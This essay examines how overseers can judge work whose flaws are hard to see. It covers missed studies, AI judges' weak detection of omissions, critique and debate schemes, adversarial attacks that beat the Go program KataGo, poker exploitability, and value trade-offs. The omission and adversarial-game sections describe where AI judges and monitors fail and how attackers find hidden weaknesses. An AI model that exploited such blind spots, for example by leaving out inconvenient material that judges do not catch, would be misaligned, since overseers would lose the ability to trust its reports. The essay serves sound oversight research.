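One substitute for the shelf is a second search. Suppose one person finds 40 relevant studies and another, working separately, finds 30, and 24 studies are on both lists. The second person found 24 of the first person's 40, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the relevant studies, then 30 is 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general,

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each person found and m is the number that both found. Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 studies, so about four are missing.

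Biologists call this method capture–recapture, because they use it to count wild animals by tagging some and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. Epidemiologists use it too. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* compares sources to estimate how many infections the official system misses, using Chapman's version of the formula:

total ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

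This gives 49.8 for the two searches, so the correction makes little difference.

Now suppose the second person learned to search from the first and uses the same database and keywords. They find 30 studies again, but 29 of them are on the first list. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 29, or about 41, and the two people have found 41 between them, so the search looks complete. If there are really 50 studies, nine are missing, more than twice as many as before.

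*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that used the method on hospital records, reports checking several conditions, including that the two sources were independent, that both defined a case in the same way, and that every match was a true one. It is hard to be sure that two searches are independent. Even if two people never speak, both will probably find the famous studies and miss those in obscure journals. This raises the overlap and lowers the estimate, so it is usually safer to treat the result as a minimum. An unpublished study may have no chance of appearing in either search, in which case the method can't count it.

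With more sources, statisticians can try to model how the searches depend on each other, but the estimate then depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes work by Rücker and colleagues on two systematic reviews, which try to find every relevant study. For a review on blocked bile-duct stents, a model chosen by hand estimated 82 missing articles and an automatic method estimated 127. For a review on sickle cell disease, the estimates were 140 and 188, with 95% confidence intervals (116–168 and 159–223) that barely overlapped. By both methods' estimates, the reviewers missed dozens of articles or more, but the estimates don't show whether those articles would have changed the conclusions.

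### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers face this problem in lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of hundreds of thousands. The other side can't read the documents it wasn't given. One remedy is elusion testing, in which, according to the law firm Sidley, the side handing over documents reviews a random sample of those it discarded.

Suppose a team has found 1,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. It reads 600 of the discarded documents and none is relevant. By the 3/n rule for clean records, up to 0.5% of the pile could still be relevant, which is 500 documents. The team may therefore have found only 1,000 of 1,500. The share of relevant items that a search finds is its recall, and here it could be as low as 67%. If F is the number found, D the number discarded and n the size of a clean sample, the lowest recall that the sample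 doesn't rule out is

F / (F + 3D/n)

To be confident that recall is at least 95%, the team would have to read about 5,700 discarded documents without finding a relevant one.

Samples often contain relevant documents that were missed. *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, a body for specialists in electronic evidence, describes a case in which 3 of 1,078 sampled documents were relevant. That implies between 60 and 810 missed documents in the pile and a recall between 83% and 99%, which is good enough to defend in court, according to the article.

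According to the ruling on FindLaw in a patent case about a fan worn round the neck, the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its discard pile and found two that it should have handed over. At that rate, the whole pile would contain about 490 missed documents, though the sample is consistent with anything from about 60 to 1,800. The estimate counts all missed documents equally, although most of them may not matter and one email can decide a case.

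The ACEDS calculation also assumes that the person reading the sample recognises every relevant document. If the reader in the example of 600 recognised only 70% of the relevant documents, the 500 possible misses would become about 710 and recall could be as low as 58%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* says that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have read and marked as relevant or irrelevant. People may have wrongly marked a relevant document as irrelevant, and that document wouldn't be in the discard pile.

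Deal Genius reviewed its own sample, although it had an interest in finding nothing. An AI system that checks its own discards would be in the same position, so whoever judges its work should draw and read the sample, or have someone else do it. Even then, a sample of the discards can't reveal documents that nobody collected.

### Searching again by a different route

A judge can also look for missing items directly by running a search designed to miss different things from the original one. *Modular literature review* reports a test of this on a health-policy review. After finishing the review, the researchers ran 29 extra searches, which produced 25 records. Of these, 15 didn't qualify, two were already in the review and four were in the reference lists of articles they had identified. The other four would probably have been missed.

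The four studies were missed for different reasons. A reviewer had wrongly rejected one on its title and abstract. Another's record didn't mention a control group, and a third's abstract left out the relevant outcomes. The last was an ongoing study, and there was no obvious reason why the original search missed it. A second keyword search of abstracts would probably miss the same incomplete ones, so it would be better to follow citations or search full texts.

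An easier check is to list papers that people already know about and see whether the search finds them. *GUEST* (2026), a review about using AI for literature reviews, found every paper on its list. The researchers still thought they had very probably missed some relevant papers, because they used a single database and only one person selected the papers. Papers that people know about are usually the easiest to find, so a search can find them all and still miss others.

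They argued that the search was good enough for their purpose, because they wanted to list recurring themes, which many papers repeated. That seems right, since missing one of 50 papers matters little if 20 others make the same point. But it may matter a lot if that paper is the only one to report a dangerous side effect.

### What AI systems leave out

AI systems have made reports much easier to write, but recent systems are better at avoiding false citations than at finding every relevant source. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven "deep research" agents, which search the web and write a report, on finding early studies of how calcium binds to a heart protein. The researchers ran each agent five times and compared the results with 19 references that an expert had collected. Five agents, including GPT-5.5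 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no citations, but even the leading agent missed about half of the references. Opus 4.8 found between 37% and 74% of them depending on the run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 5% and 37%. Checking every citation in a single Opus 4.8 report would not have shown how many references it had missed.

*TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that agents found with those that experts had cited. The best agent in the main test, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the experts' papers. In a retest, three newer agents found at most 25%, and they improved mainly by listing more papers, many of them irrelevant.

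*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran three companies' products three times each on one topic. The nine reports cited 157 research papers, but only three appeared in every report and only 21 were cited by more than one product. Capture–recapture methods estimate the size of a population from the overlap between samples, and so little overlap suggests that each report covered a small part of the literature. But these methods assume that every sampled item belongs to the population, and some of the papers may have been only loosely relevant.

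The lists used for scoring have problems too. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge rated only 51% of the papers cited by human researchers at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of those chosen by the best automated methods. Authors also cite software and background work, so an agent with 25% recall may have found more than 25% of the important papers. This objection is weaker for the 19 references on the heart protein, because an expert picked them for their data.

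AI scribes draft notes from recordings of medical appointments. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the scribes' errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

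Such omissions do not always occur, and they are not always harmful. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 left out clinically relevant information, but that individual errors had little potential for harm on average. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* found no omissions in notes that an AI had rewritten in everyday language, although it found other serious errors. A system probably leaves out less when it rewrites a finished note than when it condenses a conversation.

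### Whether AI judges notice

A developer who can't afford to have people check every summary will probably use an AI judge. These judges are much better at noticing false statements than omissions.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model averaged an F1 score of 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on changes to computer code. When they inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 67% to 83%. Fu and colleagues think models miss deletions because they work by attending to pieces of text, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to.

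Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better on this test. Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score wouldn't be enough, because a judge usually has to notice missing ideas without a complete version to compare with.

Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI products, ran a more realistic test with newer judges. They took complete notes of medical consultations and either removed one fact, such as a drug allergy, or added or altered one. A judge model then read the transcript and scored the notes. Across eight versions of the judge, notes with added or altered content scored worse than the originals 79–94% of the time. Notes with an omission scored worse only 50–63% of the time, where 50% is guessing. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and letting software optimise the prompt mostly changed how readily the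 judge flagged errors, without making it more accurate.

Listing the facts in the transcript before looking at the note, then checking the note for each one, helped catch omissions. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to do the same thing and gave it plenty of room to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

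At these rates, a flag is worth following up, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes lack something important. The more careful method flags 37 of them and 23 complete notes. Of the 940 notes it doesn't flag, 113 have an omission, or 12%, compared with 15% before anyone checked. With the single prompt, the figure is about 11%.

Some of this weakness may arise because Fox and colleagues gave most of their judges no room to reason before answering. One judge built on a Gemini model caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. People aren't very good at this either. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, but they caught about the same share of the factual errors, so their difficulty wasn't specific to omissions.

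A list made first can itself be incomplete. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the set. GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 when it judged 15 words one at a time against a simple rule, but 0.67 when asked to list all the words that fit. Letting it reason first raised both scores to about 0.98. In writing tests for computer code, where no simple rule determines what belongs, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a good deal but did not help GPT-5.1. Deciding what a literature review should include is closer to writing tests than to applying a simple rule.

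Chen and colleagues also planted errors in answer keys and had models review them. The models flagged keys with an extra answer 30 percentage points more often than correct keys. They flagged keys with a missing answer only 9 points more often than correct keys, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Which schemes help with reports and summaries

Ratings are the weakest scheme for catching omissions. A rater who reads only the report can notice a false or badly written sentence but usually can't tell that something was left out, so training on ratings does little to discourage omissions. It may encourage them, because a review that leaves out conflicting studies is shorter and reaches a clearer conclusion.

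Critiques work better, because an omission is easy to check once somebody names it. If a critic says that a review of a drug has missed a large trial, the judge needs only a few minutes to find the trial, read its abstract and see whether the review mentions it. Searching for missing trials could take weeks, but the critic does that, so judging the review remains much easier than producing it. As with bugs in code, a critic's failure to find an omission doesn't by itself show that nothing is missing.

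The critic also has to search differently from the doer. In the capture–recapture example, the independent searcher added six studies to the first person's 40, while the one who had copied the first person's habits added only one. It helps to give the critic the question and sources and have it write its list before it sees the report, as in Fox and colleagues' method. A critic from another company may help too, since the three deep-research products cited mostly different papers.

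Debate gives an opponent a reason to look for the most damaging omission, but it can also reward raising trivial ones. Fox and colleagues tried several methods, one of which checked each doctor's note against about 62 facts from the conversation. It flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because doctors don't write everything down. The judge therefore has to decide which omissions matter. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66. So before the debate starts, a judge should write down what would make an omission serious and limit the opponent to naming a few omissions.

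Breaking the check into parts helps if the judge takes each source in turn and asks whether the report includes its main finding. This tests completeness, at least for the sources the judge has. Checking the report sentence by sentence tests only what is already in it.

Training a system on outcomes means rewarding recall, which requires collections in which somebody has already identified every relevant item. Such answer keys are rarely as complete as they look. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Chen and colleagues trained a model against an answer key that another model had written, and it was 1.9 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the complete key. The loss was small because the model-written key was nearly complete. A developer can also train a system on collections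 with good keys and hope that it searches as thoroughly elsewhere, but nobody would notice if it searched less thoroughly there.

Under any scheme, the judge can ask the doer for its search terms, the databases it used and everything it rejected, with reasons. The judge can then sample the rejected material and see which ways of searching nobody has tried. Providing this record takes an AI system almost no extra work, and it lets a critic challenge some omissions as explicit decisions.

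## Judging a move whose value depends on an opponent's hidden reply

An opponent in a game, a negotiation or a war chooses a reply after seeing the move, and usually has good reason to hide that reply until then. The judge therefore has to evaluate the move against a reply that nobody has made yet, whereas a judge looking for studies that a literature review missed is looking for something that already exists.

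Rock-paper-scissors is a simple case. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. This player breaks even against an opponent who plays all three equally often, but loses an average of 0.1 a game against one who always plays paper, winning 30% of the games and losing 40%.

Always playing paper is the best response to this strategy, meaning the reply that does it the most damage. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its best response than a perfect player would do:

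exploitability = v − (average result against the best response)

Here v is the value of the game, the average result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.1), or 0.1.

You can't see this weakness by testing the player against the wrong opponent. Someone who always plays rock will still break even on average against an opponent who mixes all three moves equally, so no number of such games could separate a good player from a terrible one. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the 40/30/30 player wins an average of 0.1 a game and looks better than a perfect player, who would only break even. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the 40/30/30 player loses an average of 0.1 a game, and about 280 games are enough to distinguish that loss from zero by two standard errors.

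### Proving that a strategy wins

It is hard to prove that a strategy wins, because it has to win against every sequence of replies the opponent could make. If the opponent moves ten times and has ten legal replies each time, there are ten billion such sequences, and failing against any one of them refutes the strategy.

Sometimes a single rule covers every reply. Two people take turns placing identical coins on a round table, without overlaps, and whoever can't place a coin loses. The first player can always win by putting a coin in the centre and then placing each later coin directly across the centre from the opponent's last one, because whenever the opponent finds a free spot, the spot opposite is free too. Computer scientists believe that many games have no such shortcut, though nobody has proved it. The complexity result behind debate covers games without one, but only if both debaters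 play perfectly.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth makes a similar argument about judging in general, using the example of deciding whether a program stops. He thinks checking becomes hard when the judge has to cover all possible inputs, and that this matters most when an adversary chooses the input. He says hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried a death sentence.

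Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. He also said that a judge can send back any work that is too hard to check. Wentworth wasn't reassured, because an adversary would look for work that fools the judge into thinking it is clear.

They also disagreed about how often a judge would fail to recognise a fault that someone had pointed out. Christiano asked for an example of a security flaw that is real but very hard to confirm. In entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, he had found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once they were shown it. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, and suggested unreliable juries as indirect evidence. Another reader pointed out that juries may be unreliable for other reasons, such as ignoring the official criteria.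 Christiano's best reply was that in some fields a claim can be proved even if the judge doesn't understand the argument for it. If Alice claims to have found a security flaw and he can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in.

Rejecting work that is hard to check is a good policy when the judge controls what comes in. Most websites, for example, accept a simple set of formatting marks from visitors rather than raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to check that HTML is harmless. But a judge in a contest can reject only their own side's moves. A general who turns down every plan whose consequences he can't trace still has to face whatever the enemy does, and staying put may also have consequences he can't trace.

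### Poker, where a computer can try every reply

In some games a computer can work through all the replies. Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Each of two players gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the rules fix the size of every bet. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, describe how to find the best response to a strategy by walking through the tree of everything that can happen:

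1. At each possible end of a hand, multiply the payoff by the chance that the cards and the strategy under test lead there, and add up the cases that the tester can't tell apart.
2. Wherever the deck or the strategy under test acts, add the values of the branches.
3. Wherever the tester acts, take the most valuable branch.
4. The value that arrives at the start of the tree is what the best response wins.

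A naive version of this calculation would take ten years at three billion game states a second. Johanson and colleagues shortened it by grouping the states that look the same to an onlooker, treating suits as interchangeable where they make no difference, and splitting the game tree into 24,570 separate parts. The calculation then took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

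They used the method on programs from a 2010 poker competition. The figures are averages per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). A strong professional aims to win about 50, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Program | Result against the top-ranked program | Loss to its best response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
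| Rockhopper (top-ranked) | 0 | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Hyperborean lost only narrowly to the top-ranked program, which was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO and GGValuta did about equally well in their matches, but an opponent playing the best possible counter-strategy would win far more from PULPO. PULPO's designers had deliberately given up some safety to win more from weak players.

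In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a poker strategy that almost nobody could tell from a perfect one by playing against it. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The paper gives the example of an opponent who always makes the best response and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the average over those hands has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. Even this opponent would have roughly a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

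Finding the strategy took 900 years of processor time. If checking it took about as long as the earlier checks, it used about 1/4,000 as much processor time, although the two calculations ran on different machines. The check is a true certificate because it covers even replies that no person has ever thought of. But it is possible only because the rules list every legal reply and the program's exact probabilities are available for every situation, so someone who only watched Cepheus play could not do the calculation.

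Bowling and colleagues also found that playing against a nearly perfect opponent is a poor test of other programs. The 2009 version of Hyperborean was more exploitable than the 2008 version (441, up from 267), yet it lost slightly less to Cepheus, 18.9 a hand instead of 22.5. Cepheus plays so that nobody can exploit it and doesn't target other players' weaknesses, much like someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often.

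### Looking for one good reply

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for any computer to search. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead test a program against an opponent that tries to exploit it and needs little computation. This opponent uses the program's bets so far to work out how likely it is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards, then picks the action that would be best if there were no more betting. Because this opponent plays legal poker, the opponent that exploits the program most must win at least as much on average. The simpler opponent's average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

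Lisý and Bowling tested four leading competition poker programs, including the two that came second and third in 2016. Fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three that year, but the right opponent could win more than 3,180 thousandths per hand from any of the four programs tested. That is over four times what a program would lose by folding every hand.

The bound depends a lot on how the opponent searches. It won 619 a hand from one program when it could make large bets from the start, but 5,062 when it had to wait until the third round of betting. A fifth program represented its cards in more detail, but its strategy covered only a few bet sizes. The opponent lost 536 a hand to it when limited to those sizes, although a full best response with the same sizes would have won 90. When the opponent had 56 sizes and had to wait, it won 2,403. A judge who stopped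 after the first test of this program would have concluded that it was very hard to beat.

*DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a newer no-limit program, reports that the same kind of opponent lost over 350 a hand to the program in a variety of settings. The paper concludes that either DeepStack was much less exploitable than earlier programs or finding its weaknesses needs a better search, but the test can't show which is true.

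### A superhuman Go program and its weak opponent

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for a lower bound by training a second program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position, but could not see the network's internal values. After training with about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training had used, it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players.

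The attacker was bad at Go and lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by leading it to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

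KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A judge who chose test opponents by their strength would never have picked the one that exploited it.

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions like these. The attacker's results got steadily worse, and it won none of 50 games against one network from May 2023. By the 3/n rule for clean records, that rules out a win rate above about 6%, but only for that attacker. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though the network was searching far more deeply before each move.

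Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training, which by then included more than twice as much of this practice. For the second, they ran nine rounds, each time training the defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against the improved defender. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the old type caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence. The table gives results when the defender used 65,536 steps of search per move.

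| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on hand-built positions | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The final defender in the arms race usually beat each of the eight attackers it had trained against. A ninth attacker, which had used about a quarter as much computing as the defender, won 42% of its games using another version of the ring. People find the differences between the versions subtle and all the attacks equally easy to avoid, but the defenders had learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous.

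The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the final arms-race defender at 512 steps of search, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might produce a Go program that nobody can exploit with little computing. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which made it the bottleneck. All these networks date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may be harder to exploit.

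Christiano claims that a fault is easy to recognise once somebody demonstrates it. That holds up well here, since anyone who can count a Go board can see who won. But defeating eight attackers gave no assurance about the ninth, as Wentworth's argument would predict.

### When nobody can list the replies

Bowling and colleagues mention auctions, negotiation and security as settings that the same kind of game tree can describe. That requires someone to write down every move and the value of each outcome, which nobody can do in a real negotiation.

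Suppose a building is worth £1 million to a buyer, who offers £900,000, and the seller accepts. The buyer has gained £100,000 but doesn't know whether the seller would have taken £800,000, and the seller has no reason to say. A judge could put probabilities on the seller's lowest price and calculate the best offer. That calculation works if the seller can only accept or refuse. It leaves out the possibility that the seller takes the offer to a rival buyer and comes back with a higher bid, which the judge may not have thought of.

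War and security have the same difficulty, and even the outcome may not show whether a move was good. If an army fortifies a river crossing and the enemy never attacks there, the fortification may have deterred an attack, or the enemy may never have planned one. A year without a detected break-in can mean that a system is secure, that nobody tried, or that somebody got in undetected. An attacker who knows of a weakness may also save it for when it will do the most harm. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence here than it was for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, because the timing of the wind did not depend on how much harm it would do.

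### Using an AI opponent as the critic

The most useful way to judge an adversarial move is to have an AI opponent look only for damaging replies. In a closed game, the opponent can play the reply and show what happens, so it doesn't have to persuade the judge. In a negotiation, it can only name the reply, such as the seller taking the offer to a rival. The judge can see at once that this is possible, but must forecast how likely the seller is to do it.

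If the opponent finds no weakness, the judge has learned little, but the result is stronger evidence if the search came after the last change to the strategy. KataGo's defended versions looked safe against each attacker until the next one beat them. The judge can also test the opponent on a strategy whose weakness is already known. Lisý and Bowling did this with a player who calls every bet, against whom a best response wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Their opponent won 34, so it missed about a third of the available winnings even though the weakness was very simple. The judge can also check how much computing the search used. Tseng and colleagues count a program as more robust if it takes more computing to train an attacker that beats it, so the judge can compare the effort put into the test with the effort a real opponent would make.

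The opponent used to judge a move should not be a copy of the AI that chose it. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this training caused its weakness, because an opponent with the same habits never exploits them. The copies' errors were correlated, so even millions of games between them provided little evidence of how KataGo would do against a different opponent.

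Human raters can judge only the positions they see. Many amateurs could have seen that KataGo's ring was in danger, but apparently nobody steered a game into that position until 2022. Breaking the problem into parts worked in limit hold'em because the rules determine exactly how the results of the 24,570 parts combine. But in an open contest, an opponent can attack the connection between two parts even if each is secure on its own.

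Training on outcomes has produced superhuman players of closed games, but it rewards beating the opponents they meet in training. Relying on that skill against new opponents is risky, because in Go it didn't transfer reliably from one ring of stones to another. Negotiation and war also provide few real outcomes to train on, and opponents who know that someone is learning from them can behave differently until the stakes are high.

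In contests like these, the judge can at least compare moves by how much damage the worst known reply would do and whether there would be time to respond to it. The attackers in these Go studies trained against a program that never changed. A person who had lost one ring of stones would have watched out for the next, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that also adapt while an attacker is still learning.

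## Judging a recommendation that trades one value against another

Both players in a game of Go agree on what counts as winning, but people who have to divide a health budget may not. Suppose the money can buy one extra year of life for each of 1,000 people, or 15 extra years for each of 60 others, and an adviser recommends helping the 60. Helping the 1,000 gives 1,000 life-years and helping the 60 gives 900, so the recommendation makes sense only if a year for one of the 60 counts for more. If it counts w times as much, the 60 come first when

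900w > 1,000, or w > 1.11

Anyone can check this sum in a minute. But a judge who wants to check whether w should be above 1.11 has to deliberate about it, as the adviser did.

Health services have to choose such weights. NICE, which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to England's National Health Service, multiplies the health gains of severely ill patients by 1.2 or 1.7, according to *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*, by Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues. The weight depends on how much healthy life the patients stand to lose. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, explains that a loss of 85–95%, or of 12 to 18 years, gets the lower weight. The Netherlands will pay up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 for a year of healthy life, depending on severity,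 which is equivalent to a weight of up to four.

If the 60 people qualified for either of NICE's weights, they would come first. But health economists usually count later years for less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, 15 years starting now are worth about 11.9, so the 60 people gain 715 life-years and w has to be above 1.40. A weight of 1.7 is still enough, but 1.2 isn't. The choice of 3.5% therefore matters as much as the severity weight, though a reader could easily take it for a technical detail.

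### What a judge can check cheaply

A judge can check the arithmetic and most of the facts, such as who the 1,000 people are and what the trials of each treatment found. The 15 years are partly a forecast, and forecasts are hard to check. Missing considerations are hard to notice, like any omission, but easy to confirm once somebody names them.

A judge can also check whether an adviser is consistent. Suppose the same adviser had earlier chosen one extra year for each of 520 people over ten extra years for each of 50 severely ill people. That was 520 life-years against 500, so the choice makes sense only if w is below 1.04. No single weight fits both recommendations, and the judge can see this without having a view on what the weight should be. The adviser might reply that gaining 15 years is different from gaining ten, but whether that justifies a higher weight is another value judgement.

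It also helps to work out how much the weight would have to change to reverse the recommendation. If the treatment gave the 60 people 40 years each, they would gain 2,400 life-years, and the recommendation would hold for any weight above 0.42. Hardly anyone thinks a severely ill person's year should count for less than half of someone else's, so the judge can accept the recommendation without settling on a weight, though a closer case would be harder to judge.

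### Is judging just doing it again?

There is an argument that, in close cases, judging a recommendation can't be easier than making it. To assess a verdict about values, a judge has to weigh the reasons for and against it. A judge who has done that has already reached a verdict, which is all the adviser did, so the judge saves no work.

A judge can sometimes refute a recommendation without weighing the reasons, though, by showing that the sums are wrong or that the adviser picked the 60 because a minister's daughter is one of them. The judge then knows that the recommendation is unsound, but not which group to help. Confirming that a recommendation is sound does seem to require weighing the reasons.

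Besides weighing the reasons, the adviser usually had to find the options and notice what counted for and against each. A judge who starts from the adviser's list skips that search, and recognising a good reason is usually easier than thinking of it. Similarly, the models that Chen and colleagues tested were better at judging whether an item belonged on a list than at writing the list. The search may be most of the work in an unfamiliar dispute, but the main reasons in the health budget are well known, so most of the work there is weighing them.

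Recognising a reason also doesn't show how much weight it deserves. Nearly everyone will accept that the prospect of the 60 dying young is a reason to help them, but people disagree about whether it makes their years worth 5% or 15% more.

### Taking the adviser's word for it

A judge could avoid the weighing by trusting an adviser who is usually right. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many of them dislike it. Sreenivasan's *A plea for moral deference* lists words philosophers have used for it, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". Deferring about geography is not controversial. In Davia and Palmira's *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Luc asks Sarah where Tartu is and believes her when she says Estonia. It would seem odder for Luc to believe that the money should go to the 60 people only because Sarah says so.

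In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argued that adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony or defer to moral experts. She thinks they should seek moral understanding, which includes the abilities to follow and give explanations of why something is right and to draw moral conclusions for oneself. Someone who takes an expert's word may hold a true belief without any of these abilities. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd describes a related worry, going back to Kant, that people who do the right thing only because someone told them to are not acting out of duty.

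Hills has several critics. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, replies that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities can't explain why first-hand experience matters to it. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), points out that people who don't know a moral truth have no understanding of it to lose, and may find it easier to work out why something is right once they know that it is. In *Moral Deference*, Enoch argues that people ought to reduce their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, so they are sometimes obliged to defer to someone who is more likely to be right.

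Enoch's argument fits oversight best, because an overseer cares more about reaching the right decision than about reaching it admirably. But it requires the judge to know that the adviser is reliable. Suppose a judge working alone is right 70% of the time, a good adviser is right 90% of the time and a bad one 50%. If the chance that this adviser is a good one is c, deferring is better when

0.9c + 0.5(1 − c) > 0.7

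which means that c has to be above one half. To find out whether Sarah is good at geography, Luc can look at a map. To find out whether an adviser is good at weighing lives, a judge can only compare the adviser's verdicts with cases that already seem clear, and a bad adviser may get all of those right.

The abilities Hills describes are also useful in practice. Unlike a judge who only defers, one who can follow the adviser's explanation and apply it to a new case has some chance of noticing when it has terrible implications. If millions of people defer to the same AI system, they all make its mistakes, and few people are left who might argue with it.

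### If there is no right weight

So far we have assumed that one answer is right, even if nobody can prove which. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) lists, among the possible problems with trusting moral testimony, that there may be no moral knowledge to pass on. If there is none, nobody can be reliable about the weight to give each value in the way Sarah is reliable about Tartu. The correlation r between a judge's scores and the true quality of the work is also meaningless, because there is no true quality. A judge can still check facts and consistency.

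It also matters whose weight is used. If it is the judge's own, the adviser can help the judge think it through but can't start out knowing it better than the judge does. If a parliament or a health service is entitled to set the weight, the judge only has to check that the adviser used it. For example, once NICE has fixed its weights, someone reviewing a single decision can look up how much healthy life the patients stand to lose and apply the matching weight.

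This holds even if there is a right weight, as long as the people who apply the rule read it in the same way.

### How often judges agree

AI developers write rules for how their models should behave, called model specifications. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, and gave these requests to 12 models from four developers. In one request, a user who presents to the board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. On more than 220,000 requests, at least two of the models responded in significantly different ways.

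Zhang and colleagues then asked three AI judges whether 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Judges flagging responses at random, at the same rates, would have agreed about half the time. The three judges' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42.

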